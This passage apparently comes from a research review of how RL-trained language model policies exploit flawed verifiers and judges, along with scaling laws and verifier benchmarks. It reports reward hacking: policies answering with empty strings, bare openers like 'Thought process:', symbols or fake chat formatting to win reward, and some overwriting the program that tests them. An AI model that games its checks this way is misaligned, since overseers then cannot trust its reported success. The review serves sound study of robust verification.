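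Two further experiments show that a policy may not exploit a verifier's error. In one, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so its results were close to those with an accurate verifier. In the other, the verifier accepted only a fraction of the wrong answers containing "python". When it accepted 80 per cent of them, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and the Qwen policy began to recover after about step 100. When it accepted 50 per cent, the policy did not exploit the error and learned almost as well as with the accurate verifier. This is probably because wrong answers containing "python" then earned an average reward of 0.5, less than ordinary answers earn once the policy gets most sums right. However, ordinary answers earned only about 0.2 at the start, so the outcome must also have depended on how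 fast the policy learned arithmetic.

A verifier that makes fewer errors can produce a worse policy. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted near misses both above and below the right answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier made strictly fewer errors, but the policies trained with it ended up worse, especially OLMo3-7B. A plausible explanation is that one-sided errors teach the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

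They also tried switching to the accurate verifier at regular intervals. Using it for one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the trigger stayed in the answers anyway. Once every answer contained it, the faulty verifier accepted everything, so only the accurate one distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

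### Rules, a hybrid and a fine-tuned verifier

The researchers chose the verifier's errors in these earlier experiments, whereas Huang and colleagues trained policies with real verifiers without planted weaknesses. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on maths problems with known answers. One run used only a rule-based verifier, and the others used their hybrid, which consults a learned verifier only when the rules reject an answer.

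The case for the hybrid is that rule-based verifiers reject many correct answers. On answers from a strong reasoning model, they were almost never wrong when they accepted, but they rejected up to 22 per cent of correct answers on the hardest maths dataset. On general science questions, they rejected between 42 and 65 per cent of correct answers.

Huang and colleagues first used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, as the learned verifier, without further training. It raised the policy's average score on six maths benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3, but training took 25.7 per cent longer. More training with the rules alone did not close the gap.

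They then tried to improve this verifier by fine-tuning it on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it now recognised 62 per cent of the correct ones, up from 49, and 73 per cent of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68. The table shows the best result of each training run, measured by the maths average for the first two datasets and by a set of graduate-level science questions for the third.

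| Reward | DeepscaleR (maths) | Skywork-OR1 (maths) | WebInstruct-Verified (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules, then the small model as released | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules, then the small model fine-tuned | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Rules, then general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o, their reference judge, grade answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. Its grades agreed closely with those of two human annotators. On the first dataset, the fine-tuned verifier's reward tracked the reference judge's score until about step 450. The reward then surged while the judge's score fell steeply, and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The reward and the judge's score also diverged at about step 400 on the second dataset and step 200 on the third, where the policy ended up slightly worse than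 before training.

In most of the exploits, the policy answered with either a single character, such as "{", or a long run of gibberish. The rules rejected these answers, but the hybrid passes whatever the rules reject to the learned verifier, which accepted them. This design can correct the rules' false rejections, but it can't block the learned verifier's false acceptances. The fine-tuning data may have contributed, because it came from genuine attempts to solve problems and so probably contained few answers like "{".

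Fine-tuning alone does not explain the failure. Huang and colleagues found no sign of reward hacking in the runs with general-verifier (bottom row of the table), which its developers had also fine-tuned and which also writes out its reasoning.

A test with fake answers would not have picked out the verifier that failed either. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of fake answer on each verifier. The small model accepted gibberish 20.8 per cent of the time as released and 10.6 per cent after fine-tuning, but the policy exploited gibberish only against the fine-tuned version. For empty symbols such as "{", the rates were 23.6 and 29.5 per cent. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit the released model, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the same policy found the same kinds of exploit against the fine-tuned one. Chance may have played a part, since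 there was only one run per verifier on each dataset.

xVerify, a discriminative verifier, resisted fake answers best. Its larger version accepted at most 1.1 per cent of fake answers of any main type. When Huang and colleagues used it in the hybrid, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference judge's score throughout. The policy reached 21.7 per cent on AIME 2024, a hard maths competition, while the other runs on that dataset reached at most 20.4 per cent. They conclude that developers who need a learned verifier in training should prefer a discriminative one. However, the evidence is a single run, and this xVerify model has twice as many parameters as the fine-tuned verifier that failed.

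### Openers, symbols and empty answers

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a similar failure that they found by accident. Their verifier was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general language model prompted to compare each answer with a reference and reply yes or no. During one run, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and their KL divergence from the original policy's answers surged. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." According to Gupta and Joshi, 94.26 per cent of its outputs became "Thought Process:". Ordinary solutions often begin with such phrases, so the policy probably had to learn little more than to stop after the opener.

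Zhao and colleagues then gave ten such responses to a range of judges, all from 2025 or earlier. On questions from many subjects, the Qwen judge accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 67.0 per cent of the time. The rate was 73.0 per cent for Llama 3 70B, 28.9 per cent for GPT-4o, 3.4 per cent for OpenAI's o1 and 0.5 per cent for Claude 4. Llama 3 70B accepted a single colon 77.2 per cent of the time. General-verifier, which caused no trouble in the hybrid, accepted a blank space for 66.8 per cent of MATH benchmark problems. Larger judges were often more vulnerable than smaller ones, and asking a judge to reason first or taking a majority vote did not reliably help. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped substantially, presumably because the judge then mostly just compares two answers.

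These tests cover one response at a time and give little evidence of how often training finds an exploit. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) repeated the same training run with different random seeds. The policy was a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, trained on 500 MATH problems, and the judge was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which gave one-word verdicts. Each run produced 8,000 answers and was counted as collapsed if the judge wrongly accepted 200 or more. Five of the ten runs collapsed. On GSM8K, three of ten collapsed, and in the worst of them the judge accepted 5,629 wrong answers.

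In 88 per cent of these false acceptances, the policy had written nothing. In some others, it had imitated chat formatting, with repeated labels for the assistant's turn or lines such as "You are a helpful assistant". The difficulty of the task probably helped training reinforce these exploits. Only about 15 per cent of the answers to the MATH problems were correct, so at least half of the groups of four would have contained no correct answer to compete with an empty one.

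Like xVerify, the Qwen judge in these runs gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning, but it still accepted empty answers. The success of xVerify therefore does not show that giving a direct verdict protects a verifier that has not learned that an empty answer is wrong.

### Hardening the judge

Li, Wu and Liu then fine-tuned the judge on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers, and the other half included realistic wrong answers and short strings known to fool judges of the same family. With the fine-tuned judge, none of the ten runs on either dataset collapsed. On MATH, the average number of false acceptances per run fell from 655 to 42. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, because a few runs with very high counts had raised the first average. The share of correct answers rose from 15.4 to 19.0 per cent by a rough automatic check. The fine-tuned judge also rejected nearly all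 empty answers, even though Li, Wu and Liu had built the training examples around the strings. In two of the ten MATH runs, the policy's answers still shrank to fewer than 30 words.

Hardening did not remove every exploitable weakness. A new search found 3,954 strings that the first search had missed, and for about 10 per cent of questions, at least one of them fooled the hardened Qwen judge. This is a demanding test for the judge, since a policy would have to find a string that works for the particular question.

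Zhao and colleagues used a simpler method to make their judges more robust. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting judges almost never accepted the ten test responses on most benchmarks, though the larger judge accepted some of them about 5 per cent of the time on a set of open-ended questions. The larger judge's agreement with human graders did not fall. However, Gupta and Joshi point out that the method has been tested only on fixed responses, not with a policy training against the judge.

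Another approach is to give the judge less to decide. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for agents, models that carry out tasks by using software, in this case the apps on a simulated phone. Its verifier checks every action that changes something, such as sending a message or editing a calendar entry. Programs check that the agent used the right tools, acted in the right order and on time, and filled in fields such as contact IDs exactly. A language model judges only the flexible fields, such as the text of a message, with added checks against hacking. Every part must pass, whereas in Huang and colleagues' hybrid the learned verifier could overturn a rejection by the rules.

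On 450 attempts labelled by people, 99 per cent of those the combined verifier accepted were real successes, compared with 53 per cent of those accepted by a language model judging the whole attempt on its own. An empty answer or a stock phrase can't pass the exact checks, so the main way left for a policy to exploit the verifier is through the wording of free-text fields. However, the 450 attempts did not come from a policy trained against this verifier, and Gupta and Joshi found no study of how verifier errors affect the training of agents.

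### Process reward models

Scoring each step with a process reward model does not prevent this kind of failure. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on competition maths problems, using only such a model's score as the reward. When the reward model was Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4 per cent.

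To find out what the policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its answers to new problems without changing the mathematics. The trained policy's answers had scored 0.641 on average, up from 0.246 before training, but scored 0.472 after rephrasing. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43 per cent, came from wording alone. The other 57 per cent remained after rephrasing, but little of it can reflect real improvement, since nearly all the answers were still wrong. The policy seems to have learned to write longer, more elaborate solutions that looked like competent mathematics.

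The other process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, had seemed more robust. When Tiwari and colleagues searched for token sequences that would raise its score on flawed solutions, the score fell instead. But when they used the model as a reward, it failed within 100 training steps. The policy began to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The reward model was trained to detect the first wrong step, and Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as the score for the whole answer. The policy's sentence makes no mathematical claim, so it contained no wrong step and got a perfect score. The earlier search could not have found this exploit because it only added tokens to existing solutions, while the policy left the solution out.

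### Errors that many questions share

Most of these exploits work on almost any question. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied how much this matters, using a task so small that they could compute the probability of every possible answer. The task has 64 single-digit multiplication questions and 100 possible two-digit answers, and the model has about 100,000 parameters. For each question, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64, while keeping the false acceptance rate constant.

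The effect comes from the fact that one set of parameters produces the answers to all the questions. An update that makes a wrong answer more likely on one question tends to make it more likely on others too, and an update against it also carries over. Suppose the policy gives a certain wrong answer equally often on every question. Let V be the share of all answers that the verifier currently accepts, and u the share of questions on which it accepts this wrong answer. Before division by the standard deviation, the wrong answer's advantage is 1 − V where the verifier accepts it and −V where the verifier rejects it. The average push is therefore

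u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

If the verifier accepts half of all answers, a type of wrong answer that it accepts on 80 per cent of questions gains probability. One that it accepts on only 10 per cent loses probability, because training pushes against it on the other 90 per cent. As the policy improves and the overall acceptance rate V rises, an error that spread early can become less common. The full analysis also weights each question by how often the policy gives the wrong answer there and by how strongly updates carry over between questions.

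The experiments supported the main prediction. Before reinforcement learning, 12.8 per cent of rewarded answers were wrong. When the verifier accepted each wrong answer on only one question, training cut this share to 2.5 per cent. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 questions, the share rose to 16.0 per cent, and true accuracy was 84.0 per cent instead of 97.4. In a control experiment where every question had its own parameters, the number of questions that shared the error made almost no difference. In another experiment, the degree of sharing explained 43 per cent of the variation in how far the policy shifted towards accepted errors, while the false acceptance rate explained 12 per cent.

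The size of the training steps also mattered. The rise from 12.8 to 16.0 per cent is within the margin of error, but with steps three times as large, the share of wrong answers rose by 60 percentage points on average. At the largest step sizes, even errors that worked on only one question spread. At every step size that allowed stable training, errors were more likely to spread if they were shared across questions, but sharing alone didn't determine whether they grew or shrank.

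This could explain why the weak MBPP unit tests did so little harm on average. A gap in one problem's tests rewards a particular bug on that problem only, while "Thought process:" works on most questions. Li, Pandey and Chen offer this as a hypothesis for why earlier studies disagree, and nobody has yet tested it on a large model. In the multiplication task, two fixes that removed the same number of verifier errors led to true accuracies that differed by up to 38 points. Li, Pandey and Chen recommend that developers who can fix only some of a verifier's errors look first for accepted wrong answers that the model already gives on many questions.

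### Errors that training never finds

However, many exploitable errors have no effect because the policy never produces the outputs that trigger them. Li, Wu and Liu also trained their small policy with Omni-Judge, a specialised verifier that accepts certain strings imitating chat formatting. The policy never wrote those strings, and training did not collapse even though the verifier had not been hardened. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Policies exploited six of them but never found the other two. In another experiment, the policy could overwrite the program that tested its answers, but only two of eight models learned to do so.

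A policy that doesn't exploit a verifier's weakness in one training run may still exploit it in a longer one, so the shorter run doesn't show that a list of weaknesses overstates the danger. Policies took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit the six planted biases, so a run that ended at step 400 would have missed at least one of them. The hybrid with the fine-tuned verifier also seemed to be training well for about 450 steps. Gupta and Joshi describe runs in which early attempts at hacking failed and stopped, but hacking later succeeded.

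Whether a policy learns to hack also depends on its training before reinforcement learning. In the experiment with the test program, researchers first trained six models on worked examples, 1.2 per cent of which contained hacking. Two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B did not start hacking even after training on these examples. A small amount of contaminated data can therefore make an exploit common enough at the start for reinforcement learning to reinforce it, though not in every model.

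A stronger policy may find more exploits because it can produce a wider range of outputs, but it also earns more reward from correct answers, so it has less to gain from an exploit. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of logic puzzles in which models used shortcuts more often with more reasoning effort and longer training. When Li, Wu and Liu replaced their 0.5-billion-parameter policy with a 7-billion-parameter one, the unhardened judge accepted 96, 164 and 191 wrong answers in three runs, none of which counted as a collapse. The typical run was about the same as before, with a median of 164 wrong answers accepted, compared with 168 for the small policy. Even if the risk of collapse had stayed at one in two, all three runs would have avoided it one time in eight.

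Results with General-verifier differed greatly between settings. Huang and colleagues used it in the hybrid with a 7-billion-parameter policy and saw no hacking on any of their three datasets. When Li, Wu and Liu used it as the only reward for their 0.5-billion-parameter policy, all five runs collapsed, and General-verifier wrongly accepted about half of all answers. Many of those answers stopped before reaching a result, and General-verifier wrote one into its own reasoning and accepted it.

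## Why the same score can hold up in one use and fail in another

An exploitable error does harm only when the policy produces an answer that triggers it and the score decides what happens to that answer. The main argument for using learned scalar verifiers only to gate and route rests on this. The highest-scoring answers include both the best ones and the ones the verifier overrates most. A process that searches harder for high scores finds more overrated answers, and reinforcement learning can search much harder than a gate or best-of-n. The same verifier could therefore work well as a gate and fail as a reward.

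### How far each use moves the answers

KL divergence gives a rough measure of how hard a process has searched. It is the average of

log(new probability / old probability)

over answers drawn from the new distribution. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

If a gate passes a fraction f of answers, each passing answer becomes 1/f times as likely as before, so the KL divergence from the original distribution is log(1/f), or 0.69 nats when half of all answers pass. For best-of-n, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.84 nats at n = 16. This is an upper limit, because identical answers among the samples reduce the divergence.

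Training has no such limit, because each step builds on the last. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of steps.

To apply these numbers to an exploit, suppose again that the policy opens one answer in 1,000 with a certain phrase, and that the verifier gives every such answer its highest score.

| Use of the score | KL divergence in nats | Share of resulting answers with the phrase |
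|---|---|---|
| Gate that passes half of answers | 0.69 | 0.2% |
| Gate that passes one answer in ten | 2.30 | 1% |
| Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 1.6% |
| Best-of-100 | 3.62 | 9.5% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 5.91 | 63% |
| Training until every answer has the phrase | at least 6.91 | 100% |

Best-of-1,000 comes fairly close to full training here, but it needs 1,000 samples for every question. Training can reach the same result with a handful of samples per question because its effects accumulate. This difference in sample count grows for rarer exploits. If the phrase opened one answer in a million, best-of-n would need about a million samples per question to select it 63 per cent of the time.

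### How the true reward rises and then falls

Measuring over-optimisation requires checking the true reward many times, and human labels are too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and treated its scores as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of them. Then they optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

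They write d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score over the original policy. The curves that fitted best were

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α describes how fast the true reward rises at first and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trial, but they also tested the best-of-n formula on new data. They settled on it using samples up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

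If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, where the KL divergence is 6.25.

| n | KL divergence | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

With these values, 16 samples give 79 per cent of the largest possible gain, and a million samples do barely better than 16. The gain falls slowly after its peak, so a developer using best-of-n with a moderate n loses little by misjudging where the peak is.

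The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Its coefficients come from a separate fit, so using the same numbers in both formulas would not give a fair comparison. In the experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much search different methods do. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without any search for high scores, and a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a lot. The calculations above are therefore more reliable for comparing two gates, or two values of n, than for comparing either with a training run.

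When Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning and best-of-n by proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. This is a problem for the simple version of the argument, since the method that can search hardest also produced the best result. But a developer has to stop near the peak to benefit, and the proxy score keeps rising after the peak, so it doesn't show when to stop.

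If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, more search would always help. With equal variance in the noise and the true reward, half of every gain in the proxy score would be real. Gao and colleagues infer that the true reward falls mostly because search leads to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The same division between random and systematic errors appeared in the studies of training.

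One of their test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, and its proxy score was almost four times as high, but its gold score was −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions. At 30,000 samples, for example, the answer with the highest proxy score was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55.

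Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their errors did less damage for the same amount of search. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, and they warn that the laws may not hold for models that can actively manipulate the proxy. Their reward models also scored how well an answer followed instructions on an open-ended scale, which is a different task from judging correctness between 0 and 1.

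The same rise and fall occurs in newer models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies with online DPO (direct preference optimisation), in which a judge picks the better of two new answers and training makes that answer more likely. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge supplied the gold ratings. When the training judge was a 4-billion-parameter model that they had trained to reason before giving a verdict, the policy's gold rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. When they used the same model without that reasoning training, the policy's rating peaked lower but was 542 at step 460. Which judge produced the better policy therefore depended on when the run stopped.

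### How much search a verifier can withstand

Cobbe and colleagues had found in 2021 that choosing from too many samples with a verifier can lower accuracy, even without reinforcement learning. When their 6-billion-parameter verifier picked the best of n solutions to school maths problems, accuracy rose until n reached 400 and then began to fall. They suggest that larger samples eventually include wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. By the formula above, 400 samples correspond to 5.0 nats.

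In the same study, letting the top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer partly fixed the problem. Voting worked best among the top 3 to 5 of 100 solutions, and among about the top 30 of 3,200. A vote makes it harder for one overrated solution to win, because other high-scoring solutions have to reach the same wrong answer.

Search can also stop improving results as the number of samples grows. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 82.9 per cent of problems from the MATH benchmark with 100 samples, and for 98.44 per cent with 10,000. But accuracy levelled off at around 100 samples when a reward model or majority vote selected the answer, so these methods missed nearly all of the additional correct answers.

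Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the useful amount of search depends on the data behind the reward model. Gao and colleagues had varied the amount of data, but found no clean law for it. In the newer theory, each possible answer has a normally distributed true reward, and the developer knows only the results of M comparisons between pairs of answers. If K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

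√min(log M, K)

More search helps while K is smaller than log M. Beyond that point, the data contain too little information to identify better answers, no matter how many answers the developer samples. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend that the allowed divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and much smaller proxies, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1 per cent for M itself. Plain log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the exact shape remains uncertain, but the returns from more data clearly diminish. Increasing M 500-fold,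 from 600 to 300,000, multiplies the square root of log M by only 1.4.

The trend also held when noise reversed about a third of the labels, which fits the tolerance to random errors seen in training.

The divergence at which a score starts to fail depends on how much the verifier has learned, so developers cannot treat it as a constant to look up from the earlier laws. The new theory explains why the gain has a ceiling, but not the decline after it. The proofs assume that the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the data, and optimising such an estimate harder never reduces the true reward on average. The experiments also selected or reweighted answers from fixed pools of 8,192 per question instead of training a policy. This limits the divergence to about 9 nats and leaves out answers that the original policy would almost never write.

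### Why a KL penalty may not help

Even if over-optimisation sets in as the policy moves away from its starting point, penalising that movement may help only about as much as stopping the run earlier. Gao and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

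A KL penalty discourages outputs that were rare under the initial policy, whether or not they are correct. Suppose the policy initially has a one-in-a-million chance of writing only an opener such as "Thought process:", and the verifier accepts that opener for every question. If the policy came to write it every time, its KL divergence from the initial policy would be 13.8 nats. A penalty of 0.001 per nat would subtract only 0.014 from the reward, while the exploit can add up to 1. A penalty of 0.1 per nat would subtract 1.4, which is more than the exploit can add. On questions that the policy already answers correctly half the time, learning to always be right takes only 0.69 nats, so this larger penalty would subtract about 0.07. But on a question that it gets right one time in 1,000, the penalty would cancel 0.69 of the reward for learning the correct answer.

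Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can fail completely if the verifier's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose the verifier overrates one answer in a million by more than 1,000 points. A policy that gives such answers 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise behaves like the original policy, raises its average score by about 10 points or more. Its KL divergence from the original is only 0.08 nats, far less than for a gate that passes half of all answers. If the errors instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same change would require a divergence of about 5,000 nats. With heavy-tailed errors, there are always policies that have an enormous average score and almost no divergence, but no more true reward than the original.

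This result has limited relevance to the verifiers discussed here. A score between 0 and 1 can't have a very large error, and Kwa and colleagues note that bounded rewards prevent the problem. For unbounded scores, GRPO also limits the problem when it divides by the standard deviation, because no advantage in a group of eight can then exceed 2.65. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested also showed no clear signs of heavy tails. The researchers searched for token sequences with very high scores and calculated that a policy producing the highest-scoring sequence 1 per cent of the time would raise the average score by 0.026, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. Their search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it could have missed some with higher scores.

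Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, relaxing the penalty raises the true reward without limit, assuming that reward has no upper bound. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured therefore suggest that errors in practice depend on the kind of answer. The policies that collapsed into openers or empty answers also suggest this, because many of their verifiers gave yes-or-no verdicts, which cannot have heavy tails.

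### When a gate faces the same search

In their survey of robot verifiers, Wan and colleagues divide four uses of a verifier's score by whether anything searches against it. When the score is used to select training data or to rank policies or actions, the candidates come from a process without access to the score, so average accuracy matters most. The training reward and the runtime gate, which decides whether a robot may carry out an action, are exposed to search and need a verifier with no exploitable region. The survey thus puts gating in the same class as the reward, whereas the advice for language models treats gating as the safer use.

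This ordering has exceptions in both directions, because the amount of search against the score matters more than the name of the use. The solutions that Cobbe and colleagues ranked came from a policy without access to the score, yet choosing among more than 400 of them still reduced accuracy. A gate faces little search if the policy is frozen, was never trained against the gate and gets one attempt per question. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss failure detectors with statistically calibrated thresholds, whose guarantees hold for a frozen policy but weaken once the policy trains against the detector.

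Systems often add search to a gate by retrying after a rejection. Suppose a policy answers a hard question correctly 0.1 per cent of the time, and the gate accepts every correct answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones. With one attempt, a wrong answer gets through about 5 per cent of the time. If the system retries until an answer passes, up to 100 attempts in total, a wrong answer gets through about 98 per cent of the time, even though the verifier and its threshold are the same.

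*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect on programming problems. Language models wrote solutions until one passed a benchmark's ordinary unit tests, and stricter tests then showed whether it was correct. More attempts raised the share of false acceptances, because the models solved the easy problems within a few tries and the remaining attempts went to hard ones. When a false acceptance did four times as much harm as a correct solution did good, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even with no penalty for extra attempts. When the harm was large enough, the best number was zero. False acceptances increased much more slowly for some models, and the best limit was higher when errors did less harm.

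Retries can also raise accuracy only up to a limit. If the policy doesn't change, the accuracy of accepted answers on a given question doesn't depend on the number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that a weak model can't match a strong one through retries if the strong model's first attempt is right more often than the weak model's accepted answers. They used unit tests as the verifier, but the limit applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

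Training the policy on answers filtered by score can restore the optimization pressure more fully. Suppose a developer keeps the higher-scoring half of the answers, trains the policy to reproduce them, and repeats the process. If the policy learns the selected answers exactly, each round adds 0.69 nats of divergence from the starting policy. After ten rounds, the divergence is 6.9 nats, and the policy gives only the kind of answer that ranked in the top 1/1,024 at the start. With a fixed threshold, the pressure stops growing once every answer passes, because the filter no longer removes anything.

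Raising the threshold can make the passing answers less reliable. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct and score 0.95, 49 per cent are wrong and score 0.2, and 1 per cent are wrong but score 0.999. With a threshold of 0.9, 98 per cent of the passing answers are correct, but with a threshold of 0.99, none are. For unbounded scores, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent of the true reward and have a sufficiently heavy tail, the average true reward of the passing answers falls back to that of the original policy as the threshold rises.

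Training can make a score less useful for a developer's other purposes, such as choosing the best of several answers. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) reports an experiment on GSM8K in which an answer had to be correct and put its result in a required format. Before DPO training, 30.2 per cent of single answers met both conditions, and choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised this to 73.4 per cent. After training, 64.7 per cent of single answers met both conditions, but choosing among 16 raised this only to 67.3 per cent. Selecting by score had achieved 76 per cent of the gain possible with perfect selection before training, and this fell to 9 per cent afterwards.

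The format part of the verifier still recognised badly formatted answers almost perfectly. But the share of answers in the right format had risen from 42 to 98 per cent, so checking the format now did little to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

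## What verifier benchmarks measure and whether they predict training results

Training a policy is an expensive way to find out whether a verifier makes a good reward, so developers usually test the verifier on a benchmark first. A verifier benchmark is a fixed set of answers that people have labelled as correct or incorrect. The usual result is accuracy, the share of answers on which the verifier agrees with the label. Some studies report F1 instead, which is

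2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct and recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. Recall is therefore 1 minus the false rejection rate.

### How the benchmarks are built and how verifiers score

In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers that can see a reference answer. They took questions with known results from 41 sources and had 22 language models answer 8,000 of them. At least two people labelled each retained answer, and another annotator settled disagreements. The benchmark has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The questions are split equally among those that call for a number, a mathematical expression, a choice among options and a short text.

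The harder version of the benchmark draws on about 1.45 million answers, each judged by five language models. It includes only answers on which the models split three to two, and people labelled a sample of these. Of the final 1,000 answers, 709 are wrong, so a verifier that rejects everything scores 70.9 per cent.

| Verifier | VerifyBench | Hard split |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (general model) | 95.9% | 87.9% |
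| Qwen3-32B (general model) | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o (general model) | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| CompassVerifier-32B (trained as a verifier) | 92.6% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (general model) | 83.3% | 54.7% |
| Math-Verify (rules) | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Rejecting every answer | 50.0% | 70.9% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Scores on the hard split also need careful interpretation. Math-Verify does better on it than on the ordinary split, probably because it rejects many answers and most answers in the hard split are wrong. Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B were among the five judges whose disagreements defined the hard split. For each answer in it, two or three of the five had been wrong, so they were bound to score badly as a group.

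The most common mistake is to treat equivalent answers as different. Verifiers reject a correct list of values because its order differs from the reference, or a correct equation because it isn't simplified. GPT-4o correctly judged 94.8 per cent of numerical answers, but only 87.1 per cent of answers with several values and 78.1 per cent of equations.

Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. In one of four failures that Yan and colleagues print for a gpt-oss model, the model accepted √((3 + √5)/2) as equal to (1 + √5)/2, but the human label was "false". The model was right, because squaring (1 + √5)/2 gives (3 + √5)/2. When the best verifiers are within five points of a perfect score, a few wrong labels could change their ranking.

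Verifiers do much worse without the reference answer. On the ordinary VerifyBench benchmark, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8 to 78.9 per cent, and Qwen3-8B's from 94.0 to 75.8. Yan and colleagues also tested four general-purpose reward models. These models pick the better of two responses 88 to 93 per cent of the time on RewardBench, an older benchmark, but on VerifyBench questions they scored the correct answer above the incorrect one only 62 to 70 per cent of the time.

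A second benchmark, also called *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), contains 3,989 questions in maths, physics, chemistry and biology, at the level of university courses and academic competitions. One model, QwQ-32B, wrote all the answers, which average more than 4,500 tokens. The best verifier reached about 91 per cent accuracy when it could read the whole answer and reason at length.

That figure can hide large differences in the kind of error. Qwen3-14B, a general model, had an accuracy of 91.1 per cent and a recall of 93.7. The figures for xVerify-8B-I, from the same family as the verifier that Huang and colleagues recommended for training, were 90.1 and 85.5. About 45 per cent of the answers are correct, from which the false acceptance rates can be worked out:

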